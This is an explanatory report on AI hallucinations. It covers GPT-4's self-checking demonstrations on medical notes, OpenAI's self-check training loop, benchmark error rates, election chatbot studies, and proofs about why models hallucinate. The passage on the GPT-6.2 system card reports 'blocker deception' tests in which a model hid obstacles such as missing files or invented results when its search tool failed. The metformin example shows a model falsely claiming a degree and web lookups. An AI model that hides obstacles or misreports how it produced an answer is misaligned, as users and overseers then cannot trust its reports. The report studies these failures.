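# Can language models check their own facts? Self-checking, human fact-checkers and the persistence of factual errors in GPT-style models

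## What is a hallucination, and how was GPT-4 supposed to catch its own?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The best-known family is OpenAI's GPT series, the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. People use these models to answer questions, summarize documents and write code. Much of the output is correct, but some is false, and the false parts tend to read just like the true ones. These errors are usually called hallucinations.

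When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its developers and some early testers thought the model could help catch these errors. Someone would run the model again on its own output and ask it to look for mistakes, and people would review whatever remained. How well such a self-check can work depends on where the errors come from and what information the second run has.

### How a GPT-style model produces text

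Training starts with the model learning to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that turn an input into a prediction, and moves on to more text. After enough repetitions, the guesses become good.

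Good guesses are still guesses among several candidates. "Right", "around" and "back" would all complete the sentence, and the program chooses among likely continuations with some randomness, which is why the same question can bring different answers on different days. It adds the chosen word to the text and predicts again from the longer text, and so on to the end of the answer. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.)

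After training, the model retains only its weights. According to OpenAI, it keeps no copies of the sentences it learned from, so it can't look facts up in them. When a user asks for the capital of France, the weights make "Paris" by far the most likely continuation because the training text put the two together so often. The model uses the same procedure when asked about something the training text mentioned once or never, and it can still produce a plausible-looking word.

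OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also points out that in this first stage of training the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no "true/false" labels attached. It therefore learns to predict the next word from well-written false statements just as it does from true ones.

A second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks that OpenAI published with its release, describes the steps. Human trainers write examples of good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. The trainers also rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst. A separate reward model learns from these rankings to predict how much the average rater would like a given output, and further training adjusts GPT-4 toward outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,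 or RLHF.

Accuracy affects this process through the raters. A rater who knows that a claim is false, or looks it up, can rank the answer lower. If no rater notices the false claim, the claim doesn't lower the answer's ranking, and may even raise it by making the answer look more complete.

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights after training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists among GPT-4's limitations that it did not learn from experience and generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021, when most of its training data ended. The report also states that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong, "not taking care to double-check work when it's likely to make a mistake."

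Developers can attach a search engine to a model. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, had months of access to GPT-4 before its release. In *First Contact*, a book chapter about that period, he writes that GPT-4 is not a search engine, though Microsoft had joined it to one in Bing. In such a system, the fetched pages become part of the text from which the model predicts. Having text to copy from helps considerably, but the model still writes by prediction.

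### Errors against a text and errors against the world

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card used a definition from earlier research, in which a model hallucinates when it produces content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". Two years later OpenAI called hallucinations "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The first definition compares an output with a source, while the second compares it with the facts. A definition that covers both is more useful for thinking about checkers, so this report uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible factual error or unsupported claim that the model states as fact. A factual error is any false claim in a model's output, whatever its cause. A claim is a single checkable statement, and one answer usually contains several. "Hallucination" is a metaphor, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it may encourage people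 to think of the model as a kind of person.

The same document separates closed-domain from open-domain hallucinations. In a closed-domain hallucination, a user tells the model to work only from a supplied text, and the model adds something the text does not contain. OpenAI's example is an article summary that includes information missing from the article. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently states something false about the world without reference to a particular text. OpenAI later gave an example in which its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong.

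The distinction matters because a checker needs very different things to find each kind of error. It can find a closed-domain error by comparing two texts it already has, without knowing anything about the subject. To find out that a dissertation title is wrong, it must either know the right title or look it up. If the checker is the same model, with the same weights and no search engine, it has only the information it had when it produced the wrong title.

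The two standards can also give different results for the same claim. If an article mentions a treaty without its year and a model's summary adds the correct year from training, that counts as a closed-domain hallucination, although the claim is true. If the article has the wrong year and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the article but contains a factual error. A checker that only compares the texts will flag the first summary and pass the second.

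OpenAI measured the two kinds of error differently. For closed-domain errors, it could use GPT-4 as an automatic grader alongside human evaluation. For open-domain errors, its staff had to collect real answers that had been flagged as untrue, review them, and compile a set of correct facts where they could.

### The chatbot with a master's degree

The best-known statement of the self-checking idea appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the month of GPT-4's release. In *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) warned that hallucinations are especially dangerous in medicine because they can be subtle and the chatbot states them convincingly. They advised users to verify the output, and said that GPT-4 "can be very good at catching such mistakes", both in its own work and in the work of humans. Two of the three worked for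 Microsoft Research and the third for Nuance Communications, which makes medical transcription software, and they acknowledged a bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4. They supported the claim with two demonstrations, run in December 2022 on a prerelease version.

In the first, a user asks about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and gets several sensible-looking answers. The user then asks how GPT-4 learned so much about it. GPT-4 replies that it has a master's degree in public health, has volunteered with diabetes nonprofits, and has some personal experience of type 2 diabetes in the family. When the user objects that this cannot be right, GPT-4 answers that it was just messing around and looked the information up on Google like anyone else.

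Lee and colleagues then opened a new session, which had no memory of the old one, gave GPT-4 the whole conversation and asked it to check for errors. GPT-4 identified one error, writing that chatbots do not have personal experiences or educational backgrounds and that it would be more accurate for the AI to say it had been trained on information about metformin and diabetes. In his book, Lee describes this as starting up "a second GPT-4", which is fair if readers understand that both are the same model.

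The second session did catch the hallucination, but the test was easy. It is common knowledge that a chatbot has no degree, and the training text must have contained that fact many times. The conversation also contained the answer, because the user had disputed the degree and the chatbot had retracted its story before the second session read it.

The check was also incomplete. GPT-4 did not correct its remark about Google, which was false because it had produced its answers from its weights. It also missed an error in its first answer, which described metformin as "also available as a solution for injection". Patients take metformin by mouth, as tablets or as a liquid; it is not sold for injection. This is an ordinary open-domain error, and a patient might come away from such a conversation believing it. Human readers could miss it too. A commentary on the article in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine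 for emergency physicians, pointed out the invented degree but called the reply to the opening question coherent and accurate.

### The body-mass index that nobody had stated

The second demonstration is closer to real use. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the transcript of a medical appointment, taken from a research dataset to protect patients' privacy, and asked it to summarize the appointment as a doctor's note. The patient, Meg, is a 20-year-old student who runs nine miles a day and whose nutritionist and mother are worried about her eating. The clinician measures her height as 5'5" and weighs her with her back to the scale so that she cannot see the result, and nobody says the weight aloud.

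GPT-4's note nevertheless describes Meg as severely underweight, with a body-mass index (BMI) of 14.8. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, so it can't be calculated without her weight. The figure is plausible for a patient like her, but nothing in the transcript supports it.

In a separate session, the researchers gave GPT-4 the transcript and the note and asked it to list any facts in the note that did not appear explicitly in the transcript. This request is more specific than "check for errors" because it names the kind of fault to look for. GPT-4 listed the BMI first and said the clinician had not mentioned it. But it described the figure as "calculated from her weight and height" and recommended that the note attribute it to the clinician's measurement or estimate. GPT-4 had noticed that the transcript did not support the BMI, but it assumed the figure had been properly calculated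 and did not raise the possibility that it was made up.

The clinician then supplied the missing weight, 87 lb, and asked for a revision. GPT-4 wrote that the weight of 87 lb and the height of 5'5" had been measured, "resulting in a BMI of 14.8". They do not result in 14.8. With weight in pounds and height in inches, the formula is

BMI = 703 × weight / height²

and for Meg it gives 703 × 87 / 65² = 61,161 / 4,225 ≈ 14.5. (The arithmetic is our own; the article does not do the sum.) To reach 14.8 at that height she would have to weigh about 89 lb.

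The difference hardly matters medically, as either figure is dangerously low. The problem is that GPT-4 gave the number first, without any basis, and then added measurements to justify it. A doctor who read the original note might have wondered where 14.8 came from. The revised note wrongly presents the measurements as the source, which makes the unsupported claim harder for the next reader to notice, even though the check had found it.

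A comparison of the note with the transcript, line by line, turns up more:

| Claim in GPT-4's note | What the transcript contains | Did the check list it? | In the revised note |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI of 14.8 | A height, but no weight and no BMI | Yes | Still there, now with a calculation that does not produce it |
| Signs of malnutrition and cardiac complications | The clinician mentions downy hair and an irregular heart rhythm | Yes, as not specified by the clinician | Now with the signs spelled out |
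| Blood tests | The clinician wants to check electrolytes and blood count | Yes, as not specified by the clinician | Now with the test the clinician named, plus a reference to "her anemia" |
| Patient denies feeling suicidal | The clinician asks; the patient never answers the question | No | Still there |
| Discussion of hospitalization with the patient and her mother | Nobody mentions hospitalization, and the mother has not yet come in | No | Still there |

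The error in the fourth row is probably the most serious. When asked whether she feels suicidal, Meg replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness. A note that records this as a denial could lead the next clinician to skip the question. GPT-4 missed this error when it checked the note, although it had the transcript and an instruction that covered this sort of claim. Two of the three flags it did raise were partly mistaken, because the clinician had mentioned the physical signs and said what the blood tests were for. Acting on the second flag improved the note by adding the signs, but the revision also introduced the claim that Meg was anemic, which nobody had said in the transcript or the follow-up request.

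Lee and colleagues presented the episode as a success, in which GPT-4 "identified several errors and corrected the note." A less generous but fairer reading is that a self-check can find closed-domain errors that a hurried person might overlook, but somebody still has to compare the note with the transcript. ACEP Now similarly concluded that notes of this kind required careful review.

Both errors the article showed, the degree and the BMI, were ones a checker could find from common knowledge or from the text in front of it. They are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could catch its own open-domain errors. The only evidence on that is the line about injections, and neither a single miss nor two hand-picked successes can establish a rate. The three researchers did not offer one, and closed by asking how much more fact-checking than proofreading such output would need, and how far GPT-4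 could help with it.

They also reran their examples on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released to the public in March 2023, and reported that it no longer produced the hallucinations in the two demonstrations. Lee also writes that the released model gives a much different reply to the question about metformin. These results are encouraging about the first pass but aren't evidence about the second, because those mistakes were no longer there to catch. The researchers cautioned that the model's behavior might improve or degrade as OpenAI kept changing it.

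### Self-checks as training data

OpenAI put the same idea to work inside GPT-4's training. Here the check does not run when a user asks a question. It runs beforehand, in bulk, and its results help to shape the model. OpenAI set out the procedure in the system card:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the response, with an instruction to list all the hallucinations in it. If it finds none, the process moves on.
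3. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the response and the list, with an instruction to rewrite the response without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the new response, again with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the new response as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

OpenAI then adds the pairs to the human rankings in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns from the rankings which answers human raters prefer, and from the pairs to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. When it later scores GPT-4's outputs in training, it should give higher scores to answers that resemble the rewritten ones, and GPT-4 should gradually come to write that way on the first attempt. The method is attractive because nobody has to read the answers, and the loop can run on as many prompts as OpenAI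 is willing to pay for.

However, no person or outside source checks whether the new response is clean. OpenAI acknowledges this, describing the second response in each pair as free of hallucinations "according to GPT-4". If both checks miss an unsupported claim and it stays in both responses, little harm is done, because the claim gives the reward model no reason to prefer either version. It is worse if the rewrite adds a new unsupported claim, or elaborates on an old one, and passes the final check. The reward model would then learn to prefer the faulty version. For example, if the final check had accepted Meg's revised note, with its 14.8 and its anemia, the reward model would have learned to prefer an invented number with a reason attached over one without.

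The overall results don't show how often this happened, which depends on how good GPT-4's lists were. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations on OpenAI's internal tests, but that gap reflects all the differences between the two models.

OpenAI used the loop only for closed-domain hallucinations, where GPT-4 can check its response against text in the prompt. For open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI relied on people, collecting ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, along with additional labeled comparisons.

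## How often do current models state false facts?

Published error rates for models of the past year range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted, which are easy to miss because several different quantities are called the "hallucination rate".

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with ten claims in each answer, and 20 of the 1,000 claims, or 2%, are false. The share of answers containing an error could then be anywhere from 2%, if two answers contain all the false claims, to 20%, if each false claim is in a different answer. Testers who count only answers with a major error get an even lower figure, and they have to decide what counts as major.

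Tests made of short questions, each with one right answer, often use another measure, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and says it doesn't know the answer to the other 10. It has answered 10% of the questions wrongly, but it scores 50% on this measure because it gave a false answer to 10 of the 20 questions it failed to get right. The 50% describes how the model behaves when it lacks the answer, but people often misread it as the share of the model's answers that are false.

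### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's first figures for GPT-4 showed how much it had improved on GPT-3.5, but not how often either model hallucinated. On internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. A 19-point gain is large, but it could mean a rise from 40% to 59% or from 75% to 94%, and the difference would matter to users.

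OpenAI published factual error rates for its models when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The models answered prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT, and they could search the web. A grading model, also with web access, then identified the claims in each answer and marked errors as major or minor. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT had used until then, got 12.9% of its claims wrong, and 20.6% of its answers contained at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%.

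If GPT-4o's errors had fallen at random, about 75% of answers with ten claims would have contained at least one. Only 20.6% of answers contained a major error, so either most errors were minor, or they were concentrated in a few answers, or the typical answer made far fewer than ten claims.

Since a model did the grading, OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims independently, who agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Disagreement on 25% of claims is still large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The comparison between GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking is more reliable than either rate alone, because the same grader marked both and its mistakes should affect both roughly equally.

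OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, again with realistic ChatGPT prompts and a grader that could search the web. According to the website Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong and 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

These last two numbers are hard to reconcile with the 4.5% and 4.8% that OpenAI reported four months earlier for a model with the same name. The share of false claims had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, while the share of answers with a major error had risen by half. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, but it would be strange for an update to make claims much more accurate and answers worse. More likely, OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader, or the way the grader split answers into claims. Readers can therefore compare models within either round of testing,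 but cannot treat the drop from 12.9% in August to 0.8% in December as evidence of progress.

### What OpenAI measured for GPT-6

OpenAI (2026) used a different test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and ran Astra on them. It then measured how often responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The improvement was largest at the settings where the model reasons least before answering.

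OpenAI warns that the absolute rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations especially likely to produce hallucinations. The test benefits from using questions that people really asked, but it contains only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong. It is therefore likely to miss false claims that no reader doubted, such as the line about injectable metformin in GPT-4's reply.

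A test set built from old failures also tends to exaggerate the next model's improvement. Answers vary from run to run, so even an unchanged model would avoid some of the flagged errors on a second attempt. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is fair if the flagged conversations came from still older models, but biased against GPT-5.6 Sol if many of them were its own.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports different figures from an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark probably doesn't measure how often the models state false facts about the world. OpenAI lists it among the alignment results, and the same post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The two benchmark scores differ by about the same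 factor, so they may come from that evaluation.

Astra's reported rate also dropped from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% the next day, according to archived copies of the announcement that Forlini (2026) compared in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that Astra's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a change of 2.2 points reflects a few answers or hundreds.

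The next release did worse on some related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model runs into an obstacle and fails to report it. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reported several figures from the card in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). When an obstacle such as a missing file blocked a task, GPT-6.2 Astra concealed the problem 22.28% of the time, up from 11.09% for its predecessor. When its search tool was broken, it made things up in 23.00% of cases, up from 7.58%. These tests were designed to provoke such failures, so the rates don't show how common they are in everyday use. They matter here because people who ask a model to look something up will usually assume that its answer came from a search.

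### A test that charges for wrong answers

OpenAI's figures are of little use for comparing its models with other companies' models. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that uses the same questions for all of them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) draws 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It is meant to test what a model has stored in its weights and whether the model can detect the gaps.

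Most tests of knowledge reward right answers and treat a wrong answer the same as none, so a model that guesses can only gain. The scoring in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for abstention, that is, for answering "I don't know". The result is a net score from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate:

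hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = % right − % wrong

When a model has a hallucination rate of about 50%, about three-quarters of the answers it gives can still be right, on questions chosen to be difficult. For example, a model that answers 61.6% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 49.8% gives wrong answers to 49.8% of the remaining 38.4%, or about 19.1% of all questions. Its net score is 61.6 − 19.1, or about 42. Leaving partly right answers aside, about a quarter of its answers are false (19.1 out of 80.7).

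GPT-6 Astra was a model of roughly this kind in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 51% at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that its accuracy was four points higher. It also gave Astra net scores of 44 and 43 at two lower settings.

Those results come from version 1 of the benchmark. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which leaves out "saturated" questions, the ones that had become too easy to tell models apart. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* warns that most models score lower on it because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. Removing questions that nearly every model gets right lowers accuracy but should leave the hallucination rate roughly unchanged, because those questions hardly affect it. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this. Its hallucination rate was 51% on version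 1, and 极客公园 reported a rate of 50% from the version 1.1 chart.

Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions, so developers could train on them, but there is little sign that this has distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average and correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.991).

### Knowing more and guessing less

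When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. The top models have improved a great deal since then. The table uses accuracy and net scores from three successive leaderboards. On the oldest, from before Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model. The last two columns are calculated from the others and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

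| Model and reasoning setting | Version | Right | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 1 | 57% | 20 | 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on the current leaderboard. Yet it still gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right (last column). It makes few errors overall mainly because it gets most questions right.

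Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the board, so it answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. It must also answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which holds the top three net scores, the lowest of them 64. With its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon would score above 64 if it got more than about 66% of the questions right. It must therefore leave at least a third of the questions without a right answer, and on nearly all of those it abstains or gives a partial answer.

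These are separate achievements because they depend on different things. Accuracy depends on what training has put into the weights. Larger models tend to do better at it, as Artificial Analysis found in 2025. The hallucination rate depends on what a model does once the weights hold no good answer, and a model can do that well while knowing very little. Third place for low hallucination on the current board belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. On version 1 a model of similar size, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate of all, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would reach 0% and be useless. (Its net score would be 0, which in November 2025 would have beaten most of the models tested.)

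Conversely, a developer can increase a model's knowledge without reducing its guessing. The GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate in 2025 but lost the lead in net score by answering when they should have abstained. Something similar may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its hallucination rate on version 1.1 is 59%, according to 极客公园, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. The higher rate alone doesn't establish that it makes more errors. If GPT-6 Astra got 60% of the questions right, GPT-6.2 Astra would give the same number of wrong answers if it got about 66% right, and more if it got fewer right.

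Which profile is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts that harm as equal to the benefit of a right answer, and Fable 5.2 wins easily by this measure. Suppose a cautious model gets half of the questions right and has a 4% hallucination rate, meaning that it answers 4% of the other half, or 2% of all questions, wrongly. Its net score is 48, against 67 for Fable, which gets 79% right and 12% wrong. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the scores become 50 − 6 = 44 for the cautious model and 79 − 36 = 43 for Fable. Fable would still be the better choice for a pub quiz, but the cautious model looks better for checking drug doses, although a reference book would be safer than either.

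### Elections, benefits and other things that change

AA-Omniscience contains hard questions with settled answers. People also ask chatbots everyday questions whose answers depend on the date or place, and the chatbots usually search the web before replying.

The largest recent test of this kind is the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). It had six popular chatbots write guides to the November 2026 midterm elections for addresses in every US county, and analyzed more than 3,000 of them. The congressional district was the clearest item to judge, because every voter has a House race on the ballot and each address has one correct district. The guides named no district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time.

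This works out to about 11% of all the guides naming a wrong district, 41% naming the right one and 48% naming none. The tech news site Futurism ran the story under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate." The article itself, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), reports the wrong and missing districts correctly, giving 48% as the share of guides that did not identify a district. A voter given no district has to look it up, but one given the wrong district may study candidates who aren't on the ballot. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they typically gave no district, while Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

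However, a guide that left out the district could still give false information about the races, so leaving it out isn't quite abstention. ChatGPT added a US Senate race in Missouri, where no Senate seat was up. For an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and named two Senate candidates, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. The 11% rate covers only one checkable claim per guide, so the share of guides with any error must be at least that high.

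Other studies of election answers arrived at quite different rates:

- CyberScoop reported on a nonprofit's tests in six swing states. In the 2025 round, 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained verifiable factual errors.
- In a study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave to election questions had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
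- The consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and in 5.9% the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR.

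In the third study, counting only the errors that could mislead someone cuts the rate by more than half, which gives some idea of how much the definition of an error matters. The rate also varied by chatbot. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Both October tests took place before Fable 5.2 came out, so Claude's poor result need not conflict with Fable 5.2's place at the top of AA-Omniscience. A large store of facts is also of limited help with a registration deadline, which has to come from a current web page. The Post traced some of the errors it found to voter-guide websites that the chatbots had cited. Many of these sites were apparently written by AI.

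These studies don't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff annotated the repeated responses to 22 questions by hand and compared them with their own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored whether answers were accurate, up to date, transparent about sources and uncertainty, consistent over time and across wordings, and balanced on civic questions.

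The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but repeating them daily revealed errors that appeared on some days and not others. A tester who asks such a question only once may record a correct answer, even though a user who asks on another day may get a wrong one.

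Several chatbots also gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the answer was true for some people and false for others. A grader who checks such an answer against the English rules will pass it, but someone in Scotland who follows it may lose out on a benefit.

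## Why do models make facts up, and can training stop it?

When Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 OpenAI paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. The paper contains a theorem about why next-word prediction produces false statements even when the training text has none. It also argues that false statements survive post-training because the usual tests of language models reward guessing.

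### From recognizing true statements to writing them

The theorem starts with a task easier than writing, which is deciding whether a plausible statement, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1", is valid. A language model can do this because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write. Statements above some cutoff count as valid and the rest as false. If the model sorts badly, it must be assigning a good deal of probability to some false statements, so it will sometimes write them.

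Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. Half of the sorting test consists of valid statements drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of false statements picked at random. The cutoff is a probability of 1/E. OpenAI's researchers prove that

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

where writing error is the probability that the model produces a false statement, and δ is a measure of calibration explained below.

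The bound comes from adding up the false output implied by a sorter's two possible mistakes, accepting false statements and rejecting valid ones. If a share *a* of the false statements lies above the cutoff, each has a probability of more than 1/E, so the model writes one of them with a probability of more than *a*. If the rejected valid statements make up a share *b* of the training text, a calibrated model also puts about a share *b* of its own output below the cutoff. Valid statements below the cutoff make up at most V/E of the model's output, since there are at most V of them, each with a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be false. Adding the two amounts of false output gives *a* + *b* − V/E − δ, and *a* + *b* is twice the sorting error because the test is half valid and half false.

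The bound is informative only if the two subtracted terms are small. The first, V/E, is small when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The second, δ, is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that fall above the cutoff. OpenAI's researchers expect δ to be small after next-word training, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which should raise the model's error rate.

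### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* showed that calibrated models must hallucinate on such arbitrary facts, regardless of their architecture and even if their training data contains no errors. The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends this result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

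The facts a model saw only once are used here to estimate how many it never saw, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. This doesn't mean that the model forgets whatever it saw once. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not in the notebook. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, this suggests that many questions will be about people whose birthdays the text left out.

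In full, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and has correction terms:

error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that appear once, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is about 19%, less δ. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points, so the theorem is informative only for large training sets. OpenAI's researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get its error down to about s, so nobody can raise the bound much.

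*Innovation* (2026) points out an oddity in the earlier version of the theory, which defines a "fact" as anything that the source of the training documents might contain. Under that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version separates valid statements from false ones, but it has to assume that the training text contains only valid ones.

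Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished assistant. A program with a list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would make no errors. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the program's output looks nothing like ordinary text and so is badly calibrated in the sense of δ. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and OpenAI reprints charts in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. It remains unclear why post-training has not led models to say "I don't know" more often.

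### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, and any chance above zero makes guessing better than abstaining. OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

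They propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability q of being right, the average score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and the 10% guess now scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to t = 0.5.

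Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the SAT used to do it. OpenAI adds that tests should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this change. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, but a single model could do best at every stated threshold. A separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still favors a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

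### What the inevitability proofs prove

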